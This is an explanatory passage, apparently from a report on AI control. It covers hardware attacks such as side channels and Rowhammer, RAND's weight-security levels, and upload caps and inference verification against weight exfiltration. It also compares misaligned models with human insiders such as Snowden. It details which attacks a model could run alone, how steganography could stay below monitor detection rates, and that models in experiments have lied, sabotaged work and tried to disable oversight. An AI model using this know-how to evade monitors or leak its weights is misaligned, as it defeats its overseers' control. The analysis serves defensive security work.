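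NVIDIA's standard advice was to switch on error correction, which repairs a single flipped bit in each small block of memory and detects two. *GPUBreach* assumed that it was off. Two cloud providers leave it off by default, because it takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. Four months later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction isn't sufficient. Its more intense pattern of activations produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for *GPUHammer*. With error correction off, the time to gain extra privileges fell from about 22 hours to about one minute. The attack still worked with error correction on, because three flips in one block could pass as a repairable error. In that case, the attackers needed four days to find suitable places in the memory, then less than two minutes to complete the attack.

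These results don't yet extend to the largest AI systems. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the stacked memory in most data-centre AI chips, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. Those cards may be better protected, or the attack pattern may not suit them; the experiments don't show which. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row is activated. Checking what the card sends to the driver would block *GPUBreach*'s route from GPU to host, whatever memory the card has.

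### Attacks that need hands or a receiver

Confidential computing is meant to protect a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. The processor encrypts the program's memory and signs an attestation, a statement that a genuine chip is running the expected code. An AI developer could use confidential computing to run a model on a rented server without trusting the server's owner. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on this protection.

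In the TEE.fail attack, the attacker inserts a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. The encryption has no random element, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and the attacker can use these repetitions to recover keys. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating-system kernel. Two attacks from the month before, Battering RAM and WireTap, had worked only on the older DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail works on DDR5 and therefore on the latest servers.

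The keys it recovers include those that sign attestations, so an attacker can run an AI workload with no protection while the customer receives a valid attestation that NVIDIA's confidential computing is protecting it. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Flashbots, a company that builds on such hardware, explains in *Zero Trust Execution Environments* that these server designs never covered attackers with physical access, so the customer has to trust the cloud provider. The practical defence is to control who enters the server room.

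An **air gap** is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside. Every computer still gives off radio waves, heat, sound and often light, and software can vary these to send a message. In 2014, Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel demonstrated AirHopper, in which a program on an isolated computer used the display cable as a radio transmitter. A mobile phone one to seven metres away picked up the signal with its FM receiver, at 13 to 60 bytes a second. Shielding the computer or keeping phones out of the room stops the attack. An attacker normally has to get hostile software onto the isolated computer first. An AI developer who isolates a misaligned model has already put it there, so the model would still need only a receiver.

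The table sorts the experiments by what an attacker needs.

| What the attacker needs | Experiment | Result | Main defence | Could a model do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code on the machine | VMScape | 32 bytes a second from host to guest | Clear the branch predictor | Yes |
| Code on the machine | Hertogh and colleagues | Another customer's key in 15 hours | Keep other guests' memory out of the hypervisor's reach | Yes |
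| Code on the machine's GPU | Lin and colleagues | Control of the host, after four days of preparation | Stronger error correction, row counters | Yes, if it may run GPU code |
| Physical access and a compromised kernel | TEE.fail | Secret keys in three minutes | Guarded server rooms | No, someone must install the board |
| Code on the machine and a receiver nearby | AirHopper | 13 to 60 bytes a second | Shielding, no phones | No, it needs an accomplice or a compromised phone |

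A "yes" in the last column means only that the attack requires no other person or device. The model would still need the skill, a vulnerable chip and data worth reading on the same machine. An attack marked "no" may still be partly within a model's reach. For example, a model that had taken over the kernel would already have done the software part of TEE.fail.

### What 32 bytes a second can buy

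At VMScape's speed, copying a one-terabyte disk would take about 990 years, but copying the disk's 256-bit (32-byte) encryption key takes one second. An attacker who can also get the disk's encrypted contents, for instance from a backup on a poorly protected server, can download the whole terabyte over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours and decrypt it with the key.

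The experiments were more complicated than this calculation suggests. If the 98.7% accuracy applies to each byte independently, all 32 bytes are correct about two times in three, and the attacker would have to repeat the reading to be sure. The search also takes far longer than one second. Each attempt takes 18 minutes and 43% succeed, so the average is about 42 minutes per key if failed attempts take as long as successful ones. Reading was also a small part of the cloud attack. At one byte a second, a single pass over the 256 bytes it needed takes just over four minutes, and nearly all of the 15 hours went on finding those bytes and correcting errors.

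Limits on how much data can leave a machine, which may work well against bulk theft, therefore do little to protect keys and passwords. Frequent key changes help more. A key that expires after an hour is useless to an attacker who needs 15 hours to extract it, unless the attacker has kept a map of the victim's memory and can read the replacement quickly. Better still, the developer can keep valuable keys off any machine that runs an agent.

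A stolen login is worse for AI control than a stolen disk key, because the model could use the login to send commands through a monitored channel under someone else's name. The monitor might allow those commands if they came from a trusted account.

### How much weight the experiments bear

Specialists carried out all of these attacks, usually on machines they expected to be vulnerable. *GPUBreach* assumed that the attacker could learn certain kernel addresses by some other means, and could only simulate the bit flips on two further cards. In the cloud experiments, the researchers used their own machines as both attacker and victim and placed them on the same host. A real attacker would need luck or patience to share a host with a particular target. The security company Kaspersky considers a real VMScape attack unlikely and notes that encrypted virtual machines add protection. That protection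 is still worth having against a model, which would need a person's physical help to break it with TEE.fail.

The companies concerned also rated these risks very differently. Google paid more than $150,000 for the cloud attack, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given, and $600 for *GPUBreach*. The comparison is rough because the flaws behind *GPUBreach* were in NVIDIA's products, not Google's.

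Few attacks of this type are known from real intrusions. Hertogh and colleagues write that before their own work there were no reports of realistic speculative attacks on commercial clouds. Their attack ran on Google's and Amazon's systems for weeks, and neither company's monitoring detected it. If defenders can't detect an attack they agreed to in advance, the lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

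A better explanation for the lack of reports is that attackers have cheaper options. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes an automated run in which an unreleased model produced 948 ways to gain full control of a Linux system from an ordinary account, at an average cost of $1,279. One of these might be enough to escape from a container, but in a virtual machine the agent would still have to get past the hypervisor. As developers move agents into virtual machines and fix the software, the hardware will become a more attractive target.

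### Have models found hardware flaws?

There seems to be no documented case of a model discovering a new flaw of the Spectre or Rowhammer type, or using a known one to leave a sandbox. *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, by the chip-design supplier Arteris, observed that neither Anthropic's Mythos nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced a side channel in a processor. Both companies have since released stronger models.

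Models have found flaws close to the hardware by reading source code. Anthropic used one to review Caliptra, a small unit built into other chips as their root of trust, which checks that the software a chip starts is genuine. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model found an error in the update process that could allow the unit to run unverified firmware. The flaw is in the lowest layer of the trusted computing base, but it is in firmware, so the manufacturer can correct it with an update. Tyson's *Firm says AI-assisted security analyzer found 16 bugs in OpenRISC CPU core* describes a tool from Caspia that checked about 32,000 lines of an open processor design in under a minute and reported 16 bugs. Caspia says that a widely used conventional checker found only two of them. These figures are the company's own, and the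 tool applies more than 150 fixed rules with help from language models, so they don't show what a model could find by itself.

Unlike reading a design, discovering how a finished chip behaves takes measurement, which an agent can do by running timing experiments on the processor beneath it. The agent also doesn't have to discover a new attack, because the code for both *Rain* and *GPUBreach* is public, and Google and Amazon each used the *Rain* code to reproduce the attack. A model would have to adapt such code to an unfamiliar machine, which took the researchers considerable expertise, and the machine would have to lack the fix that usually accompanies publication. Cloud companies still run many older processors for which the complete fix is too slow to use. A laboratory could test the danger by giving a model the published code and one of these older machines, but none appears to have reported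 doing so.

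## Threat models of how model weights could leave

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, of which side channels are only one. RAND focused on the weights because a thief who has them needs little else. Training a comparable model takes data, expertise and a lot of computing power, and GPT-4's training reportedly cost $78 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. By the time RAND published the report, at least one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

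### How RAND made its framework

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed a route if it found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack. Where there was no public evidence, it listed a route if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to become practical, or if several testified that attackers had used it in secret. The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each of five classes of attacker would be to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company with basic security.

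Each security level is the protection a company needs against one of these classes.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, a second factor at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights on servers only, a log of every access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
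| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on an isolated network or in tamperproof devices, eight layers |

A security layer counts as independent if it should still hold after an attacker has completely broken all the others. RAND wants this redundancy because a state may have dozens of zero-days, and each could breach a layer that its designers thought secure.

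RAND assigned measures to levels using expert judgment, which is least reliable at the top of the scale. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the two highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024 and called for research to make it possible. The SL5 Standard, covered in a later section, takes this work further.

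### Where the laboratories stand

The laboratories have mostly disclosed individual measures. Rinberg, a Harvard researcher, writes on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic has adopted upload limits to prevent the theft of weights. One of his co-authors works at Anthropic, so the claim has an inside source, but it is not a company commitment. OpenAI requires two independent layers of network isolation for risky code, which resembles RAND's rule for SL3. This requirement covers only the network, so it would not stop a thief from copying the weights directly to a hard drive.

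Outside estimates are broader and vaguer. Many of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 believed that companies had already implemented many of RAND's recommended security measures, especially at the lower levels. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that most leading developers might already be taking the lower-level measures that protect their research secrets. Both estimates come from consulting experts and reading the literature, so they are weaker evidence than an inspection of a company's systems.

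### When the attacker is the model

RAND considers human attackers, who are either outside the company or on its staff. A misaligned model already runs on the processors that hold its weights, and if it also works as a coding agent, it may write the software that protects those weights. The table lists RAND's nine categories and the number of attack routes in each.

| Category | Example | If the model is the attacker |
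|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Exploiting zero-days | Much easier, since agents run code as part of their work |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Deceiving staff, finding exposed passwords | Easier, since agents hold credentials and read files where people leave them |
| Undermining access control (4) | A backdoor in login software | Much easier if the model writes that software |
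| Bypassing the security system (3) | Wrong settings, forgotten copies of the weights | Easier, since agents change settings and copy files |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Training an imitation on the model's answers | Easier, since the model can help the imitator |
| Reaching isolated data or networks (3) | Side channels, wiretaps | Partly easier: the model is inside but may need a receiver |
| Physical access (7) | Stealing hardware, an armed break-in | Harder, since the model needs a person to help |
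| Supply chain (3) | A tampered software library | Easier, since agents choose and write libraries |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes, extortion, approved access | Mixed: the model has approved access but must recruit people from a distance |

The change in the first category is partly in skill. RAND separates attackers who have a few zero-days from those who have them at scale, because defences that stop someone with two may fail against someone with 50. It expected only capable states to have that many, for instance through laws like China's, which requires researchers to report flaws to the government first. Individual zero-days sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, while the Linux exploits that OpenAI's unreleased model produced cost an average of $1,279 each. These exploits require an account on the machine, which an agent normally has. RAND's scale puts employees at SL3 and the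 best hackers at SL4 or SL5, so a company would need SL4 or SL5 security from the day it deploys a model with an employee's access and a state's skill.

Access control rules at SL3 require two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours in which others can object. These rules protect against one corrupt employee or one stolen laptop. If one instance of a model writes a change and another instance reviews it, the second approval adds little, because both may be disposed to let the same flaw through. Human reviewers would restore the protection if they understand the code, but the company would lose much of the speed for which it uses the model.

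The imitation route is **distillation**, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an old one until it behaves similarly, without using the old model's weights. RAND worried about customers who send huge numbers of queries for this purpose. A model that produces training data for other models as part of its job could attempt something similar without unusual traffic, though it would have to get the result past whoever evaluates the new model.

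### The bandwidth argument

The weights' size is the defender's main advantage. A trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each take up one terabyte. An attacker could copy them in about 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but would need about 990 years through the VMScape side channel.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024) proposes to exploit this by capping the total data that the servers running a model can send out. With a low enough cap, even an attacker in full control of those servers could not extract the weights. A cap is relatively simple to enforce because the device enforcing it only has to count bytes, not interpret them. RAND's version at SL4 enforces the limit in hardware, for example with low-capacity cables, and RAND suggests letting out no more than about 5% of the weights' size per year.

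The difficulty is that customers' answers are also outgoing data. Consider a service that emits 2 terabytes of text a day, which is about 500 billion tokens at four bytes each. A cap that leaves this service intact has to allow 2 terabytes a day, so an attacker who sent weights instead of answers would need only half a day. Customers would notice immediately. A careful attacker would therefore hide the weights in a small share of the text, and the theft would take

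days needed = size of the weights ÷ (text per day × hidden share).

If the hidden share is 0.1%, 2 gigabytes leave each day and the terabyte takes 500 days. Models still work reasonably well when their weights are compressed to 4 bits each, which halves the time to 250 days. RAND also warns that part of a model may be enough. Many large models consist of "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each token, and a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. Stealing that quarter in compressed form would take about two months.

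The value of such a delay depends on how the company uses it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can intervene, leaks over days or weeks that a response team might catch, and leaks so slow that the model may be obsolete when the last part arrives. If the concern is a commercial rival, 500 days probably falls in the slowest group. Obsolescence is less reassuring if the model is misaligned, because an old copy outside anyone's control may still be dangerous.

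A cap hurts customers if demand grows or if the service starts to send images and video, which take far more bytes than text. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, and others thought them ineffective and damaging. The trend towards reasoning models favours a cap. According to a later comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, these models use much of their computing power on intermediate text that customers never receive, so they probably send out fewer tokens for each unit of computation.

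Researchers inside the company need limits too, and how well a limit works depends on whether the attacker is a person or a model. One of RAND's options for SL3 lets approved researchers run any code on the weights but limits each to one gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 accounts. A single thief would need 83 years to take a terabyte. Fifty working together would need 20 months, or ten with compressed weights. Fifty employees are unlikely to conspire, but 50 agents running the same misaligned model might all pursue the same goal without any recruitment. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined output of all accounts. RAND also suggests a combined limit of under 1% of the weights' size per year, so 50 agents together would need at least a century to take the weights, or half that with compression. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their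 internals needs full access to the weights, so researchers would have to rewrite or abandon some of their tools.

### Checking that the model wrote its own answers

If a cap can't be tight, the company can try to reduce the share of the text in which an attacker can hide data. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* proposes using a language model to flag passages of outgoing text to which it assigns low probability. This takes little compute and catches raw numbers. An attacker can evade the filter with **steganography** (hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary) by encoding the data in choices between equally natural words.

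Inference verification is a stricter check. To write each token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the server adds random numbers to the scores and picks the highest total. A computer generates these random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the model, the input and the seed can repeat the calculation and find which token the server should have sent. In the scheme of Rinberg and colleagues, the company logs all three and re-runs a random sample of responses on a separate trusted server. A server that swaps tokens to carry a hidden message will produce mismatches.

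Honest servers produce a few mismatches as well. Computers round numbers at each step, so the result depends slightly on the order in which a processor adds them, and this order varies with how busy the machine is. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can decide which one wins. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens are open in this way. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can use only those tokens. If the verifier would accept a set A of tokens at some position, the attacker's choice there conveys at most log₂|A| bits. With two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, the average is

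0.02 × log₂ 2 + 0.98 × log₂ 1 = 0.02 bits per token.

In the example service, that comes to 1.25 gigabytes a day, so the terabyte would take 800 days.

The measured bound is looser than the one in this simplified model. Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector left an attacker less than 0.5% of the traffic's information capacity, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. A one-terabyte model behind a service with about a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days to leak instead of one. The example service sends twice as much text, so its guaranteed minimum would be about 100 days, or 50 with compression. These figures are the worst case for the defender, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real attacks to be slower.

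False alarms are a more serious problem. The paper gives their rate as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in its list of contributions. If the company checked all 500 billion daily tokens, the first rate would produce up to 5 billion false flags a day and the second 50 million. No team can investigate that many, so the company needs a way to combine many weak signals into a few alarms. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left this to each deployment.

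*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that first measures how often honest responses contain a mismatch where the tokens were not nearly tied. It then starts with a stake of 1 and, after each new response, bets that such mismatches have become more frequent. If 10% of honest responses contain one, then at the largest bet allowed, a response with such a mismatch multiplies the stake by 5.5 and any other response multiplies it by 0.5. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. On a compromised server where half the responses contain such a mismatch, the stake grows by about 66% per response and passes the alarm threshold of 200 after about 11 responses. The probability that honest traffic ever triggers an alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor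 runs.

This guarantee holds only while traffic resembles the calibration traffic. The company may need to measure the honest rate again if the model, the server software or the mix of questions changes.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models, against an attacker who doesn't know the seed and one who does. Against the uninformed attacker, the monitor raised an alarm in every simulated stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. It raised no alarms on honest traffic. The 2025 detector, set to raise an alarm at the first token it classified as dangerous, missed all of these attacks and raised alarms on nearly all the honest streams.

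An attacker who knows the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties, where mismatches also occur without an attack. The monitor caught such an attacker every time on Qwen3-32B at 0.0258 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it missed a faster leak, of 0.0304 bits per token, in every stream of 250 responses, because that model's output is noisier even without an attack. At this rate, which is close to the 0.1% assumed earlier, the example service would lose 1.9 gigabytes a day and the whole terabyte in about 530 days. The monitor might detect the leak in a longer stream, but the experiment doesn't show that it would. Since a server normally needs the seed to choose tokens, a company should plan for an attacker who knows the seed unless it moves token selection to another machine.

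Re-checking takes a moderate amount of computing power. It requires one pass over the finished text, which processors handle 3 to 10 times faster than writing it token by token, and the company needs to check only a sample. If the service sent 500 million messages a day and 1% of them carried hidden data, re-checking 0.02% of all messages would find about 1,000 that carried it. The company also has to store every input, output and seed in a log that nobody can alter, keep the choice of samples secret, and protect the trusted server, which holds another copy of the weights.

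Verification has a larger gap when the model is the attacker. It confirms that the server ran the model correctly, so it works against a person or model that has taken over the server. Rinberg and colleagues note that it does not protect against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. An agent with permission to read its own weight file could encode the weights in its answers. The trusted server, running the same model on the same input, would produce the same answers, so the check would pass. The developer has to prevent this earlier, by making sure that no agent can read the weights as data.

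### What a bandwidth limit leaves open

None of these limits protects small secrets. Even the slow leak that escaped detection on Qwen3-30B-A3B would transmit a 256-bit key in about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that such rates may slow the theft of weights enough but don't protect small secrets.

Attackers could also steal **algorithmic insights**, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the 2024 framework to these insights and find 44 ways to steal them. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a group that obtained two years of insights would need only an eighth of the computing power to reach the same result. A misaligned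 model could therefore steal insights instead of weights, if it had accomplices or machines outside to train a successor.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main proposed defence is compartmentalization, under which each person knows only what their work requires. They define five levels to match RAND's five classes of attacker. The lower levels extend normal good practice, while the top two may require isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. AI agents make compartmentalization harder because they are most useful to a company when they can read the whole codebase and help every team, which gives them more knowledge than any compartment should contain. Giving each team's agents separate access and memory would help, but it would also make them somewhat less useful.

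Network limits also can't prevent physical removal, since a terabyte fits on a small drive. RAND's SL3 requires two locked or guarded points between any public space and the servers, with regular searches for unauthorized devices. Closing the network may simply lead human thieves to try physical theft instead. It is a real gain against a model, because the model then has to persuade, pay or deceive a person who can enter the building.

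Limits on outgoing data also miss an unmonitored copy inside the data centre, but some of RAND's measures against theft would still hinder one. SL2 requires the company to track every copy of the weights on its network. SL3 allows at most 20 people to make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each one. Confidential computing, which RAND recommends at SL4, could go further, because the processor would decrypt the weights only for code that the company has audited and signed. If that code includes the monitor, nobody can run the model without it. The physical attacks described in the previous section matter less here, since a model can't carry them out itself. Confidential computing would mainly suit the systems that serve customers, where the code rarely changes, rather than research, where it changes every day.

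RAND's remaining option for researchers lets them run any code on the weights and produce unlimited output, provided they work on a computer with no outside connections and carry no storage devices in or out. This stops a human thief, who gains nothing until the weights leave the room. But a misaligned agent working there could still start an unmonitored copy without breaking any rule about outgoing data, and interfere with the research. To guard against the model as well as the thief, a developer would have to control which programs may load the weights inside the isolated network and record what each program does.

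## The comparison with human insiders

A misaligned model inside an isolated network is in much the same position as a disloyal employee there, whom security departments call an insider. It has legitimate access, it knows the systems, and its colleagues rely on its work. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes how Google now applies this idea to the agents it uses internally, treating an untrusted agent like a potential rogue employee who can already enter the office. The company plans on the assumption that a powerful agent may be trying to evade oversight, copy a model out or create an unauthorized deployment, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026).

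Under the official American definition, an insider threat arises when someone with authorized access uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models meet both parts of this definition. The American military already runs models on classified networks, and in experiments models have sabotaged work, lied and tried to disable oversight. The definition doesn't require malice, so it also covers harm that a model causes by mistake. When Google reviewed a million coding tasks carried out by its agents, most of the events its monitor flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness. However, most government rules define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so the programmes that monitor staff may not cover AI models.

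Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That is a fair description of the access both have, but the same defences may not work against models, because most of these defences rely on facts about people.

| Defence | What it involves | Why it works on people |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Checking a person's past before and during employment | Debts, lies and divided loyalties leave traces |
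| Least privilege | Giving access only to what the job requires | People can't misuse what they can't reach |
| Separation of duties | Dividing a sensitive task among several roles | One dishonest person can't complete it alone |
| Two-person approval | Requiring a second person's consent to a risky act | Accomplices are hard to find and may report the approach |
| Logging | Recording what people do and looking for anything unusual | Investigators can trace an act to a person |
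| Deterrence | Dismissal, lawsuits, prison | People have careers, families and freedom to lose |

### Two thefts from intelligence agencies

Edward Snowden worked for a contractor as a systems administrator at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he began downloading classified documents in bulk on 12 July 2012 and eventually removed about 1.5 million. His employer reported him to NSA security after he failed to return from leave. It did so on 5 June 2013, 328 days after the downloads began and the same day the first newspaper article based on the documents appeared.

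Several existing defences failed to stop Snowden. The NSA checked a shared database of security clearances in March 2009, shortly before an entry appeared that later led the CIA to refuse him access, and the database sent no alert about the new entry. Investigators who rechecked his background in 2011 never contacted his former CIA supervisors, and their only character references came from his mother and his girlfriend. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's network drive was unusually full and asked why, but he gave an explanation that fitted his job. The NSA's monitoring raised no alarm because moving large amounts of data was part of that job. The NSA did not require two-person approval for copying data to removable media. The House Intelligence Committee concluded that this requirement and two other fairly simple measures, automatic detection of bulk downloading and disabled drives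 on most workstations, would have greatly reduced the theft or stopped it.

The Committee was hostile to Snowden and did not interview him or his co-workers directly. An article in Common Dreams (2016) disputes parts of the Committee's account of his life, citing a state record that he had passed the high school equivalency test. The Committee's findings on access and controls are more reliable than those on his character, partly because auditors later confirmed many of the weaknesses it reported.

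The second theft was from the CIA unit that develops hacking tools. In the spring of 2016 an employee took at least 180 gigabytes of data, according to TechRadar's *The WikiLeaks breach might just have done the CIA a favor*. The agency learned of the theft nearly a year later, in 2017, when WikiLeaks published the material under the name Vault 7. FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020) reports that staff shared administrator passwords, that nothing restricted the use of thumb drives, and that the unit had not divided its network to keep the tools apart. CPO Magazine adds that nobody could audit activity on the server that held the data. The CIA's own task force admitted that the agency had been too slow to adopt safeguards it knew it needed after breaches at other agencies.

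The NSA was also slow to tighten its security after Snowden's leaks. It drew up 40 improvements and by June 2015 reported that 34 were complete. In August 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General published an audit of seven improvements that concerned users with privileged access. The NSA had properly implemented two of them and partly implemented two more. It had not reduced the number of privileged users, and the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. An AI developer's list of adopted safeguards deserves similar caution until someone outside the company has inspected them.

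### What the CERT collection shows

CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied insiders since 2001. *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on its collection of more than 3,000 incidents, which include fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property and espionage. The most common stress recorded before an incident was the loss of a job (375 incidents), followed by resignation (245). No other stress appeared in more than 55. Thieves most often took data out by email (141 incidents), removable media (90) or paper (80), and saboteurs mostly altered or deleted important data. The typical offender in these figures is losing or leaving a job and uses ordinary access and tools.

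That picture may largely reflect how CERT selects its cases. The collection contains publicly disclosed incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. It omits insiders whom nobody noticed or whose employers handled the matter quietly, and it probably underrepresents skilled and patient ones. The CIA's task force recognized this problem in its own case. It wrote, as quoted by Daily Dot, that if the thief had given the data to a hostile state that kept it secret, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

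Gardner and colleagues recommend 22 practices, including least privilege, separation of duties and a baseline of normal behaviour for each worker. They also warn that "not all insiders can be stopped", and advise organizations to prepare to keep operating after an incident. That advice suits a fraud or a leak, but not an incident the organization could not recover from, such as the escape of a dangerous model's weights.

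### Vetting and deterrence

After Snowden's leaks, the House committee argued for evaluating staff continuously instead of reinvestigating them every five years. The Federation of American Scientists lists foreign travel, foreign contacts and financial disclosures among the information this would draw on. A model has no personal finances or travel history, so this kind of vetting can't be applied to it.

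A developer can test the model instead, and far more thoroughly than an employer could test a person. It can place the model in a tempting situation, record what it does, then restore it to the same starting point and repeat the test. An employee would notice if an employer kept offering the same bribe. If 3,000 independent runs produce no misconduct, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate in that situation is below 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognizes the situation as a test and behaves well for that reason, all 3,000 runs are misleading in the same way. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing a model in the setting where it will work, which should make the test harder to recognize.

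Copies of one model also share dispositions, so passing a test means something different for a model than for a person. Suppose that vetting leaves a 1% chance that any given worker is disloyal. Among 1,000 employees, about ten will be disloyal, and the other 990 may notice and report them. If the same 1% applies to a model, there is a 99% chance that none of its 1,000 copies are disloyal and a 1% chance that all of them are. The average is ten in both cases, but many defences depend on most of the staff being honest. The real contrast is less sharp, because the same model may behave differently under different instructions. Shared dispositions also help the developer, since misconduct by one copy is evidence about all of them, and the developer can withdraw them together. The warning has to reach everyone who uses the model, whereas the CIA's warning about Snowden did not reach everyone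 who needed it.

Of the defences against human insiders, deterrence transfers worst to AI models. A model can't go to prison. Its developer could threaten to retrain it or shut it down, but may do both anyway when a better model is ready, so the model gains little by behaving well. Gardner and colleagues also recommend positive incentives, because employees who feel supported by their organization misbehave less. The nearest equivalent for a model is alignment training, but control measures are designed for the possibility that this training has failed.

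### Permissions and approval

Companies usually give people standing access based on their role, because requesting access for every task would waste their time. An agent can receive access for a single task and lose it when the task ends. Buck Shlegeris points out in Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* that AI workers could work under such fine-grained permissions with little difficulty. Under this kind of rule, an administrator could search colleagues' drives, as Snowden did, only for a task that required it.

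However, workers can pool their permissions. Snowden persuaded several colleagues to give him their credentials, which let him reach documents that his own account could not. Thousands of agents, each with narrow access, could together reach nearly everything if they communicated and coordinated, as agents did in July 2026. Least privilege for agents therefore has to limit what they can pass to one another as well as what each can open.

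Separation of duties and two-person approval both assume that a second worker might refuse. A second copy of the same model might not (see the previous section), so the second worker has to be a person or a sufficiently different model. People are too slow to check everything. Shlegeris considers a scenario with 200,000 AI coders, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, equivalent to 6 million people. If a reviewer can check work ten times as fast as a person could do it, checking all of it would take 600,000 reviewers on duty around the clock, and checking 1% would take 6,000.

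This is less damaging than it looks, because two-person approval has never covered everything people do. The rule that might have stopped Snowden applied to one act, copying data to removable media. A developer could likewise require human approval only for a short list of acts, such as copying weights or changing permissions. Making that list complete is difficult, since a harmful change to an apparently unimportant program might never reach a human reviewer.

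### Records and resets

Employers can't record everything their staff do. Gardner and colleagues spend several pages on privacy law, including European rules that limit what a company may collect about its staff and how it may use the information. A developer can keep every command an AI agent issues and every word it writes, but it must still protect any personal data in those records.

More records don't necessarily make misconduct easier to find. Snowden's transfers looked normal because his job involved large transfers, and an agent that trains models or reorganizes data will also move a lot of data. Speed also leaves less time to detect misconduct. A worker at 30 times human speed could do the thinking that Snowden did over 328 days in about 11. A developer therefore needs to detect misconduct in minutes or hours, whereas both agencies took most of a year. OpenAI's replay of the July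 records suggests that such fast detection is possible, at least for a known incident.

Developers can also stop an agent as soon as they suspect it, whereas an employee who expects to lose a job may have weeks to copy files. Developers can then delete the agent's working memory and restart it from a clean state, which ends any plan held only in that memory. This nearly satisfies Lampson's rule that a confined program should remember nothing between runs. But a reset doesn't remove notes the agent left in files, code it has already handed over, or a disposition that training put into the weights.

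### Who would write the infrastructure?

These advantages all require computers that enforce the rules correctly, because a permission system can't restrain an agent that can rewrite it. Pistillo and colleagues cite Terry Childs, a network engineer who had legitimate control of San Francisco's fibre-optic network and denied the city administrative control over parts of it. Shlegeris asks to what extent the AI workers in a company full of them would be in a position like Childs's.

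In his optimistic case, the AIs only use the company's infrastructure, with roughly the permissions a machine-learning researcher has now. They submit jobs to a scheduler, the program that decides what runs where, and existing software isolates each job from everything else. In the pessimistic case, the AIs also rewrite the scheduler, the operating-system kernels, the routers and the drivers that connect the processors. The company then has to defend itself against flaws in a large body of new code that possibly disloyal AIs wrote.

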